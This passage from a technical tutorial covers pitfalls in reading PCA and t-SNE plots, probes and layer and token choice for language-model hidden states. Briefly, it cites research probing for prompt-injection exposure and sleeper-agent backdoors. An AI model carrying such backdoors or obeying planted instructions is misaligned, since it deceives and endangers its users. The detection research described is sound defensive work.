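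Ning and colleagues skip the centring step to keep the origin in place. The first component then tends to point towards the average hidden state, and its share reflects both how far that average is from zero and how much the texts differ. They also sometimes rescale every hidden state to length 1, which keeps its direction but discards its original length.

Another common choice is to divide each column by its standard deviation. In the three-feature example, this would give all the features equal variance and make the third as prominent as the first. It works there because each feature has its own column. In a real model, the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and a feature is usually spread over many columns, so rescaling the columns may not bring out a weak feature. It does prevent a few columns with huge values from dominating the plot.

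### Very large hidden values

Such columns are common. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes "massive activations", a few coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. They typically occur at one token position, with nearly the same values for every input. They appear to steer attention, and removing them can damage performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once the massive activation appears, the affected token's hidden state keeps almost the same direction and size across inputs and later layers.

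A single token can dominate a PCA plot. If 1,000 hidden states have 5,120 columns, each with a variance of 1, and one entry is changed to 8,000, that entry adds about 64,000 to its column's variance. All the other variance adds up to about 5,120, so the first component holds about 93% of the total. The plot then shows one distant point and a cluster containing the other 999. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of about that size in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reports that one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance in layers with such values. Models whose values grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds of components.

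*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token position cut that component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7% without that position, so this remedy does not work for every model.

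They also show that such a component inflates "variance explained". Their sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds hidden states from a small number of learned directions, explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Likewise, two components that explain 99% of the variance may describe little more than one outlier.

The retailer's table has one row per message, taken at the last token. A large value that is the same in every row disappears when PCA centres the table, so massive activations are less likely to cause a problem there. Averaging over tokens can reintroduce the problem. If the first token always has 8,000 in one column, it contributes 400 to the average for a 20-token message and 200 to the average for a 40-token message. The first component would then mostly measure message length. Leaving out the start-of-text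 marker is not always enough, since Qwen3-4B has no such marker and develops a massive activation anyway. Checking the norm of the hidden state at every position before averaging is safer.

### Why checkpoints trace smooth curves

Researchers can also use PCA to follow a model through fine-tuning. They save checkpoints at regular intervals, compute a summary of each one, such as its average hidden state over a fixed set of texts, and plot the checkpoints as a path. The path often forms a smooth arc, but the bend does not necessarily mark the moment when the model switched from learning one thing to another.

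Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a path with no phases at all gives the same picture. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus an independent random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them. The geometry of the walk therefore barely depends on the particular random steps, so every such walk has nearly the same principal components.

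These components turn out to be waves. PCA depends on the inner products between positions, and the inverse of their matrix has 2 along the diagonal and −1 on either side, apart from one corner. Multiplying by this inverse takes second differences, which measure how sharply a sequence bends. Its eigenvectors are cosines, and its kth eigenvalue is roughly (πk/n)² for a walk of n steps. Slow waves bend least and have the smallest eigenvalues here, so they have the largest in the original matrix. The coordinate on component k and that component's share of the variance are

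$$\text{coordinate}_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k} \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

When PCA is applied to a high-dimensional random walk, the first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. The walk's projections onto these components follow cosines, the second at twice the frequency of the first. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola that turns halfway through the walk. Other pairs of components give more complex Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formulas.

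Real training can look very similar to a random walk, although it is not a pure one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the weights of ResNet-50-v2, a version of the image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed, over 150,000 training steps. Paths from the middle of training strongly resembled the random-walk curves, except for extra variance along the first component, a sign of steady drift in one direction. The experiment used weights instead of hidden states, but the argument applies to any path made of many nearly perpendicular steps.

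PCA can also extract oscillating components from signals that merely change gradually over time or space. Dyer and Kording discuss Shinn's work on these "phantom oscillations".

Suppose the retailer's researcher saves 50 checkpoints and sees an arc in a PCA plot that turns at checkpoint 25. A random walk would produce the same arc, so the arc is no evidence that the model learned products first and tone second. A turn away from the halfway point would not be enough evidence by itself, because the steps shrink if training slows down, and this can move the turn. The researcher could simulate random walks with the same step lengths and see whether their arcs turn in the same place. Plotting the product labels' accuracy and the replies' tone at each checkpoint would be more informative, and it needs no PCA.

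Some regular shapes in PCA plots reflect real structure. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that its vectors for the number of protons formed a spiral in a PCA plot. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, with more variance in the slower ones. The spiral also separated odd from even numbers, which noise would not explain. The researchers then kept only the first k components of the network's internal vectors, set the rest to zero and ran the remaining layers. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy. This shows that the network can work with the information in those components, but not that it uses the spiral itself.

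### How t-SNE makes a picture

t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. For each hidden state i, it assigns every other hidden state j a probability of being i's neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_j - h_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert h_k - h_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The algorithm then adjusts σᵢ for each point until 2 to the power of the distribution's entropy, in bits, equals the perplexity. If a point has only two others near it, at squared distances of 1 and 4, a width of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 and a perplexity of 1.6. A width of 2 gives 0.59 and 0.41 and a perplexity close to 2. Points in sparse regions get a larger width, so they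 have about as many effective neighbours as points in dense ones.

The algorithm makes the probabilities symmetric by setting pᵢⱼ = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n. It then places a point yᵢ in the plane for every hidden state and computes a second set of probabilities from the distances between these points:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

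t-SNE measures similarity in the plane with a Student-t distribution, which falls much more slowly than a Gaussian. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 drops to about 1% of its peak at a distance of 3, while the Student-t curve drops that far only at a distance of 10. Pairs that are moderately far apart in the full space can therefore end up very far apart in the plane, which leaves room between groups.

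Finally, t-SNE moves the points by gradient descent to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution is from the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two points move closer together if their p is larger than their q, and farther apart if it is smaller. Separating true neighbours raises the loss a lot, because their p is large, while placing points side by side that are far apart in the original space raises it only a little. Implementations usually start from random positions and multiply every p by a constant for the first few hundred steps. This multiplication, called early exaggeration, pulls the points into tight clumps.

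UMAP, a popular alternative from 2018, builds a graph linking each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in the plane so that their graph there is similar to the original.

### What goes wrong in simple cases

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Distill, 2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE on data whose structure they already knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, both appeared about the same size in the plot, because the widths σᵢ adapt to local density. The apparent size of a cluster therefore does not indicate how varied its members are.

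Distances between clusters in the t-SNE plots were also unreliable. With three clusters of 50 points each, two near each other and the third much farther away, a perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the tested perplexities gave a good result.

They also drew 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. At a perplexity of 2, the t-SNE plot seemed to show dramatic clusters, but at 30 the points were spread evenly, which is a fair picture of a high-dimensional Gaussian. A researcher who tried several settings and kept the most striking plot would have reported clusters that did not exist. Stopping the algorithm too early can also mislead, since it leaves pinched shapes that look like lines or single points.

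### Proofs about t-SNE clusters

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that if hidden states form clear clusters, t-SNE will show them when distances within each cluster are nearly equal, as they are in a round high-dimensional cloud, and distances between clusters are somewhat larger. Earlier work by Linderman and Steinerberger had shown that early exaggeration pulls the points of a cluster together, but it did not rule out the clusters collapsing into one another. Arora and colleagues tracked the clusters' centres and showed that they stay apart.

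For t-SNE to separate round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, their centres need to be a distance of order d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 5,120 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, that is about 8.5, while a typical point is 72 from its own centre. t-SNE can therefore separate clusters whose centres are much closer together than the clusters are wide. PCA can fail on such data if there are many clusters. Arora and colleagues show a mixture of ten Gaussians that t-SNE separates and PCA merges, because two components cannot represent all the differences among ten centres.

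Real data rarely meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked seven datasets with known clusters and found violations in all of them. They also found five real datasets where t-SNE failed to separate the clusters, even though the neighbour probabilities had clear clusters. Better optimisation did not help. On the three datasets where they tried other algorithms, a different method produced much clearer clusters but scored worse on t-SNE's objective, so the problem was the objective. A t-SNE plot without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the data have none.

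Most readers make the opposite inference, from clusters in the plot to clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that readers cannot tell from a t-SNE plot how strong the clusters in the data are. They measured strength by the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points, with a maximum of 1. For any dataset with a positive score and any fraction ε, however small, there is another dataset with ε times that score and the same set of possible t-SNE plots.

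The proof works because adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of p_{j|i} by the same factor, which cancels. In the example above, changing the squared distances from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104 leaves the probabilities at 0.82 and 0.18. Before the change, the second point was twice as far away as the first. Afterwards, it is only 1.5% farther. A large enough constant makes all the points almost equally far apart without changing the plot.

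Bergam and colleagues built a different dataset whose t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from that of a dataset of 2,638 blood cells. Conversely, they proved that any two plots t-SNE can produce from n points can come from two datasets whose corresponding distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In both of these datasets, all pairs of points are nearly the same distance apart, which is common in high dimensions.

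A t-SNE plot that exaggerates clusters in this sense can still be right about which points belong together, although the width of the gap between them means nothing. For example, two groups of hidden states might have a variance of 1 in each of 5,120 dimensions and centres 20 apart. Two members of the same group are then typically 101.2 apart and two members of different groups 103.2, so the silhouette score is only about 0.02. A t-SNE plot with a wide gap would greatly overstate that difference. But the groups are 20 standard deviations apart along the line between their centres, and a probe in that direction would make almost no errors. The impostor in the blood-cell example also kept the order of the distances, and so kept each cell's nearest neighbours.

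Adding a single point can greatly change a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed. In high dimensions, the mean is closer to nearly every point than the points are to each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. A researcher could spoil a t-SNE plot this way by adding the average hidden state to the data as a reference mark.

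t-SNE can also understate how far outliers are from other points. The probabilities p_{j|i} sum to 1 for every i, so even a very distant hidden state has neighbours that pull it in. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a t-SNE plot of many points, the gap between one point and the rest cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, whatever the input. In practice, it seldom exceeded 0.2 times that diameter. On a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

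### How researchers use these plots

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used plots of this kind, mostly from data visualisation, including 75 that used t-SNE and 31 that used UMAP. They judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances, densities or the separation between labelled classes. They recommend PCA or a related method for those comparisons, but researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

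Interviews suggest that hand-tuning helps make the plots look so convincing. Eight of the 12 practitioners interviewed had adjusted the settings to get an interpretable or attractive picture with well-separated groups. The review does not cover language-model research, but researchers in that field face the same temptation. A later section examines UMAP clusters of reasoning types.

Jeon and colleagues' advice on outliers conflicts with Bergam and colleagues' results. The advice rests partly on a user study in which people found outliers most accurately with t-SNE and UMAP, and t-SNE may well help people find points just outside a cluster. For extreme outliers, such as a token with a massive activation, Bergam and colleagues' theorem and fraud example are stronger evidence than the user study, and listing the hidden states with the largest norms works better than any plot.

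### What a plot is good for

Plots can help researchers find mistakes and form hypotheses. If 30 of the retailer's messages form a separate island, they may be duplicates, empty texts or messages in another language, which a researcher can check in a few minutes by reading them. Colouring the same plot by message length, product and source can show that the two clouds are separated by one of these rather than by anger. A PCA plot can also support the claim that a property is prominent in a particular set of texts, if the researcher reports the share of variance on each axis.

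Before interpreting a PCA plot, the researcher should look for very large values and repeat the analysis without the first token position if the table includes it. Fitting PCA on half the texts and projecting the other half shows whether the pattern depends on a few texts. SOCR's notes also list parallel analysis, which compares each component's variance with what it would be if the columns were unrelated. Shuffling each column separately makes them unrelated. A component that comes from one huge column will be just as large after shuffling, so this check also identifies it. Plotting components three to ten may reveal a feature that the first two don't show, although a probe is a more direct test.

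For t-SNE, Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing the task first, then a method and a numerical quality measure that suit it, and tuning the settings by that measure instead of by eye. The researcher can repeat the plot with several perplexities and random starting positions, and can run t-SNE on Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix as the data to see what clumps it produces when there are no clusters. Any group that remains after these checks still needs a test in the full 5,120 dimensions, such as a probe scored on held-out texts.

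## Small networks whose features are known in advance

Researchers choose the features themselves when they train small networks on artificial tasks, so they can check whether a PCA plot omits an important one. They can't check this for a language model such as Qwen3-14B, because nobody has a complete list of the features it computes.

### One easy feature and one hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a four-layer network to compute two outputs from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy output was a copy of one input. The hard output was 1 if the sum of four other inputs was odd and 0 if even. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. After training, the network got both outputs right on every held-out list.

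They then recorded the hidden states just before the output and measured how much of the variance each feature explained. The measurement used a regression that predicts the hidden state from the feature's value, the reverse of probing. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the first paper, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed in each.

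The network's last step is a linear classifier on these hidden states, so a linear probe could read both features perfectly. But when Lampinen and colleagues ran that step on only the first two principal components, the easy output stayed perfect while the hard output was at chance, and it stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components. t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA when there was one easy feature, but with enough easy features it also failed to show the hard one.

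The network used the hard feature even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. Adding or subtracting the difference-of-means direction for either feature flipped that feature's output on every test input. The other output changed only when the shift was extremely large. Flipping the hard feature's output took a smaller shift because its two groups of hidden states were closer together.

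The imbalance can also affect probes. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states, using a label that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were good predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. This makes it more likely that the retailer's probe relies on capital letters instead of anger.

### Learning order and multiple encodings

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately. Before training, when its weights were random, a linear classifier could already predict that feature from the hidden states with at least 98% accuracy. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature.

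To test whether this head start explained the gap, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

Another reason is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. A network could compute it from OR (at least one input is 1) and NAND (not both are 1), or from one unit that detects "X but not Y" and another that detects "Y but not X".

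| X, Y | XOR | First encoding: OR, NAND | Second encoding: X but not Y, Y but not X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

XOR equals the sum of the two units minus 1 in the first encoding and their sum in the second. The first encoding gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same code, and the second gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same code. Each discards information that the other keeps, so no formula can convert either one into the other. If all four inputs are equally common, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either pair of units, even though the units only compute XOR. By contrast, X explains all the variance of a unit that copies X.

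Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression using the exact pattern of the hard feature's inputs (16 possible patterns for four inputs) instead of the feature's value. This captures every encoding that uses only those inputs. The gap between the two features stayed large in networks that had learned both together. In networks that had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases it reversed slightly in favor of the hard feature. Learning order and the variety of encodings thus account for most of the gap.

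Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, though some of that difference follows directly from the p(1 − p) factor in the variance. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, a noun's identity explained far more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural, apparently because identity had more possible values. If the same is true of the retailer's model, which learned to name products, the product may explain much more variance than anger does.

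The easy feature does not always dominate. Image classifiers with residual connections learned colour before shape, but favoured shape in pictures of single objects. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature.

### Similarity scores that mislead

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. For each network, the researcher measures the distance between the hidden states of every pair of inputs. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists of distances, so the networks' coordinates don't have to match.

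In the first paper, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that computed the same hard features could each look more similar to a network that computed only easy features than to each other. They also report that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on the easy one alone and very different from those trained on the hard one alone. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

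The XOR table shows how this can happen. Across the six pairs of inputs, the correlation between the distances in the two encodings is −0.79. The correlation between the distances in either encoding and those in a network that copies X and Y is −0.32. By this measure, each XOR network is more similar to the copying network, which doesn't compute XOR, than to the other XOR network.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved how much freedom there is in a two-layer linear network, which computes

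$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

A two-layer linear network maps an input x to the output W₂W₁x, and its hidden state is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden states but not the output. One example uses weights that arrange the hidden states in the shape of an elephant while the network still performs its task perfectly. A similar example uses a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits.

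However, ordinary training is unlikely to produce the elephant. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the training data fully determine the distances between the network's hidden states. Braun and colleagues showed that tolerance to noise in the weights, but not accuracy on new data, favours solutions with this kind of fixed geometry. Comparing two networks with RSA is a reliable guide to their function only when such a constraint applies to both.

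The opposite problem occurs when networks share a geometry but use it differently. Some networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, arrange the numbers in a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that start from this circle. One multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers, and the other averages their positions and uses the resulting point inside the circle. A plot of the circle cannot show which algorithm a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, so whether they differ depends on the level of description.

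### The argument from homomorphic encryption

A system could also rely on a feature that none of these tools can find. Lampinen and colleagues support this claim with homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy version uses addition modulo 97 and the secret key 58. Encryption adds 58 to a number, so 12 and 20 become 70 and 78. A computer without the key can add these to get 51, since 148 − 97 = 51. Someone with the key subtracts 58 twice, modulo 97, and gets 32, the correct sum. This toy handles only addition and is easy to break, but real schemes are secure and can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications. Every intermediate result stays encrypted, and decrypting it gives the matching intermediate result of the original calculation.

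A system can compute with a feature that is not linearly readable at any intermediate step, as in homomorphic encryption, so a failed probe or a shapeless plot cannot on its own establish that a system doesn't use a feature. This does not show that trained networks compute this way, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints push learning systems towards simpler formats. The linear readouts in a language model also push it towards simpler formats.

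### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often judge a simplified description of a network by whether it reproduces the network's behaviour. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that how well it does so can depend heavily on the test inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The transformers had to predict closing brackets whose matching opening brackets were at least ten positions back.

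They then simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors whose dot products determine where attention goes. One method projected these vectors onto a few leading directions found by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. Another replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. Both methods used vectors from 1,000 training strings.

Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to nearly match the original's predictions on new strings with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The leading directions seem to have captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but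 missed finer distinctions that the original needed on unfamiliar arrangements.

A simplification can also make the original model look more capable than it is. Forcing each position to attend only to its highest-scoring key made the model slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The largest gap came from simplifying one attention head that appears to copy words from earlier in the code. When predicting repeated words, the simplified model agreed with the original 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

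Fitting the directions to more varied inputs might have reduced these gaps. The retailer's researcher should repeat any such test on messages unlike the 400 used to compute the components.

### When the leading components are enough

A few leading components recovered most of the accuracy in the nuclear-physics networks of Kitouni and colleagues. The individual components just before the output also resembled terms in physicists' formulas. The first followed the general rise in a nucleus's binding energy with its size. But the component that matched the pairing effect, which depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are odd or even, was only the seventh. They measured accuracy by the average error in the predicted energy, so leaving out a small correction like this reduces accuracy only slightly. The omission would matter much more if the task were to predict the pairing effect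 itself.

PCA can work even better when the features are similar in difficulty. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. In theory, a model that tracked each process separately would need 10 dimensions, while one that tracked every combination of their states would need 242. During training, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance fell to about 10. No process was much easier than the rest, which may be why none of them appeared only in the later components.

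The same approach can predict a detailed shape. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer of these sequences would keep updating the probability of each state, and plotting all the resulting sets of probabilities gives a fractal. A linear regression from the transformer's 64-dimensional hidden states reproduced this fractal, including on held-out data. When the researchers shuffled which probabilities belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the centre, which shows that it could not have produced the fractal from just any set of hidden states.

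Lampinen and colleagues still see some value in representational analysis. The prominent features in their networks did affect the output, and the networks that looked alike shared some computations. They think the bias limits how complete an explanation can be, but does not make its positive findings wrong. Interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually use probes or principal components to choose which directions to test.

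### How similar are fine-tuned language models?

These networks are smaller than fine-tuned language models. Their features are independent by design, whereas the features of ordinary text are correlated. Researchers also usually train these networks from scratch, while a language model has already learned a huge number of features before fine-tuning begins.

The first principal component of a language model's hidden states may also reflect massive activations rather than an easy feature. In the small language model Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that this component explained about 93% of the variance in several middle layers, compared with 4–5% in untrained copies.

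*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the same information can move from the "factual" side of a direction at the start of a conversation to the "non-factual" side by the end. Lampinen and colleagues could not have seen this effect in their simple networks.

Still, some of the results carry over to pretrained language models. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave Qwen3-1.7B sequences from hidden processes like those in the fractal experiment, without fine-tuning the model. A linear probe on the first nine principal components recovered the ideal observer's probabilities well in some early and late layers. With 243 components, it recovered them almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. The fractal appeared again, but with visible noise.

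Dai and colleagues also replaced hidden states with those from another sequence to see whether the predictions changed to match that sequence. In some cases, replacing the whole hidden state in the first few layers didn't have this effect, although the probe already worked well there. In OLMo-2-1B, another small language model, the replacement failed altogether even though the probe worked.

The result about learning order may be the most relevant to fine-tuning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the easy feature first and then added the hard one, the hard feature explained little of the variance, just as it did when the network learned both together. A fine-tuned language model learns new features last, and usually from far fewer examples than it saw before. If the same pattern holds, a new feature could change the model's output while barely appearing in a PCA plot. A new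 feature that is simple, common in the data and useful for many outputs could be much more prominent.

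## Choosing the layer and the token position

For a 60-token message, Qwen3-14B computes 2,460 hidden states, one for each combination of 41 layers and 60 positions. Most probes and plots use only one of them, and the choice can determine whether the result is strong or absent, because a feature that is barely detectable at one layer and position may be easy to detect at another.

### Early, middle and late layers

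At layer 0 a hidden state holds only the token's identity. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that the earliest layers change little after the first phase of training, which fits the idea that they mainly turn raw tokens into basic features. Properties of a whole sentence appear in later layers, because attention must first combine information from several words. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, probed seven Qwen2.5 models for whether a factual statement was true, and the first layer gave an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60.

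Even within one model, probes for different properties work best at different layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei could tell from early layers whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended, since nearly all such questions name a year. Probes for whether the answer would be correct worked best in the middle layers, and probes for refusals worked best at the last layer.

The last layer suits probes for refusals because the model uses its output only to score the next token. Attention can't use that output, since each layer's attention takes its input from the layer below. Training therefore doesn't encourage keeping information there unless it helps predict the next token. Information needed for later words can stay in lower layers, where attention can still reach it. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals usually start with "As", so the final layer has to separate them from other answers.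 The retailer's model starts its reply with a product name, so at the last prompt token its final layer should encode the product but may encode little about anger, which affects only later words.

Image models offer some support for this explanation. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to the final layer in four image transformers that do not predict the next piece of their input. In a fifth, which predicts the next patch of an image, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as it does in language models.

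### How much better are middle layers?

Skean and colleagues compared every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the final one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle.

Newer models gain less from probing an intermediate layer. Odonnat and colleagues tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 classification tasks. Moving from the final layer to 60% of the depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, about half a point on average. Recording the vector at that depth just after the layer's second normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the feed-forward block, gained 2.4 points.

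For true and false statements, Wu and Wei found the best layer at 64–80% of the depth in every Qwen2.5 model. Its AUROC was higher than the last layer's by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest. The sleeper agents in a later section also have a peak at mid-depth. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on its semantic tasks rose, dipped at intermediate layers and then recovered, usually peaking in the last few layers. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), probes for whether an agent had read planted instructions peaked very early in Qwen3.5-9B. A middle layer is a reasonable first guess, but the other layers still need to be tested.

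Fine-tuning can also change which layer gives the highest probe accuracy. Odonnat and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, probes on an image model's intermediate layers were the most accurate on images unlike those in its original training. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. A researcher who picks the best layer in the base model and probes only that layer in the fine-tuned model could miss such a shift.

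### What one position can contain

The first token's hidden state can reflect only that token. If every prompt opens with the same marker, this state is identical for angry and calm messages, so no probe can use it to tell them apart. It can still differ between a base model and its fine-tuned version, a difference used in a later section. The states at the next few tokens depend on how the message happens to begin.

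The hidden state at the end of a statement can reflect the whole statement, but it also encodes the last word itself. Punctuation has less meaning of its own, and Tigges and colleagues found that models partly summarise sentiment there. The hidden state at the last prompt token can reflect everything the user wrote. In a chat model, this token is usually a formatting marker that is the same for every message, so differences between messages must come from the earlier text. In later layers, the hidden state there also contains the model's prediction of the reply's first word. Tokens in the reply can reflect the prompt too, but a probe there may only detect what the model has already written. For example, if the reply opens with "I'm sorry you're upset", a probe at the next token could detect anger from those words alone.

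Position can matter more than layer. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, studied two models that reasoned in writing about how to move through a grid. Each position's label was the move the model would choose if forced to answer at that point. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a hidden state disposes the model to write, to select the positions where direction words had the most probability. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions had a balanced accuracy of 0.655 on other random positions and 0.751 on the selected ones. Guessing would give 0.25. Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Probes trained on sentence-final punctuation worked on that punctuation but transferred poorly to other positions.

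*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and used them to score every token in a text. Taking the highest score lowered the AUROC, because a direction fitted at one position may not work at others. A probe that has to score every token should therefore be trained on every token.

### Averaging over tokens

The mean over tokens can use information from anywhere in the text, but it gives every token equal weight. Suppose a text has N tokens, anger shifts the hidden states of k of them by a, and each token has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging shrinks the shift to ak/N and the noise to σ/√N, so the ratio of signal to noise is

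$$\frac{a}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{k}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If the last token carries the shift, its signal-to-noise ratio is a/σ. The mean over all N tokens therefore has a better ratio only if k, the number of tokens that carry the shift, is larger than √N. For a 50-token message, k must be at least eight. Averaging helps less than this calculation suggests when neighbouring tokens share noise, such as variation due to the topic.

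The trade-off may explain why neither method is better on every dataset. The research group EleutherAI found that the mean generally beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scores company-related text on environmental, social and governance topics. The last token did best on the environmental task, while taking the maximum over tokens did best on the social and governance tasks.

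With some datasets the mean adds nothing at all. Suppose two texts contain the same claim and differ only in their final token, "Yes" or "No". All their earlier hidden states are identical, because no token attends to later ones. The difference between their means over L tokens is then

$$\bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}} = \frac{1}{L}\left(h_{L,\text{yes}} - h_{L,\text{no}}\right)$$

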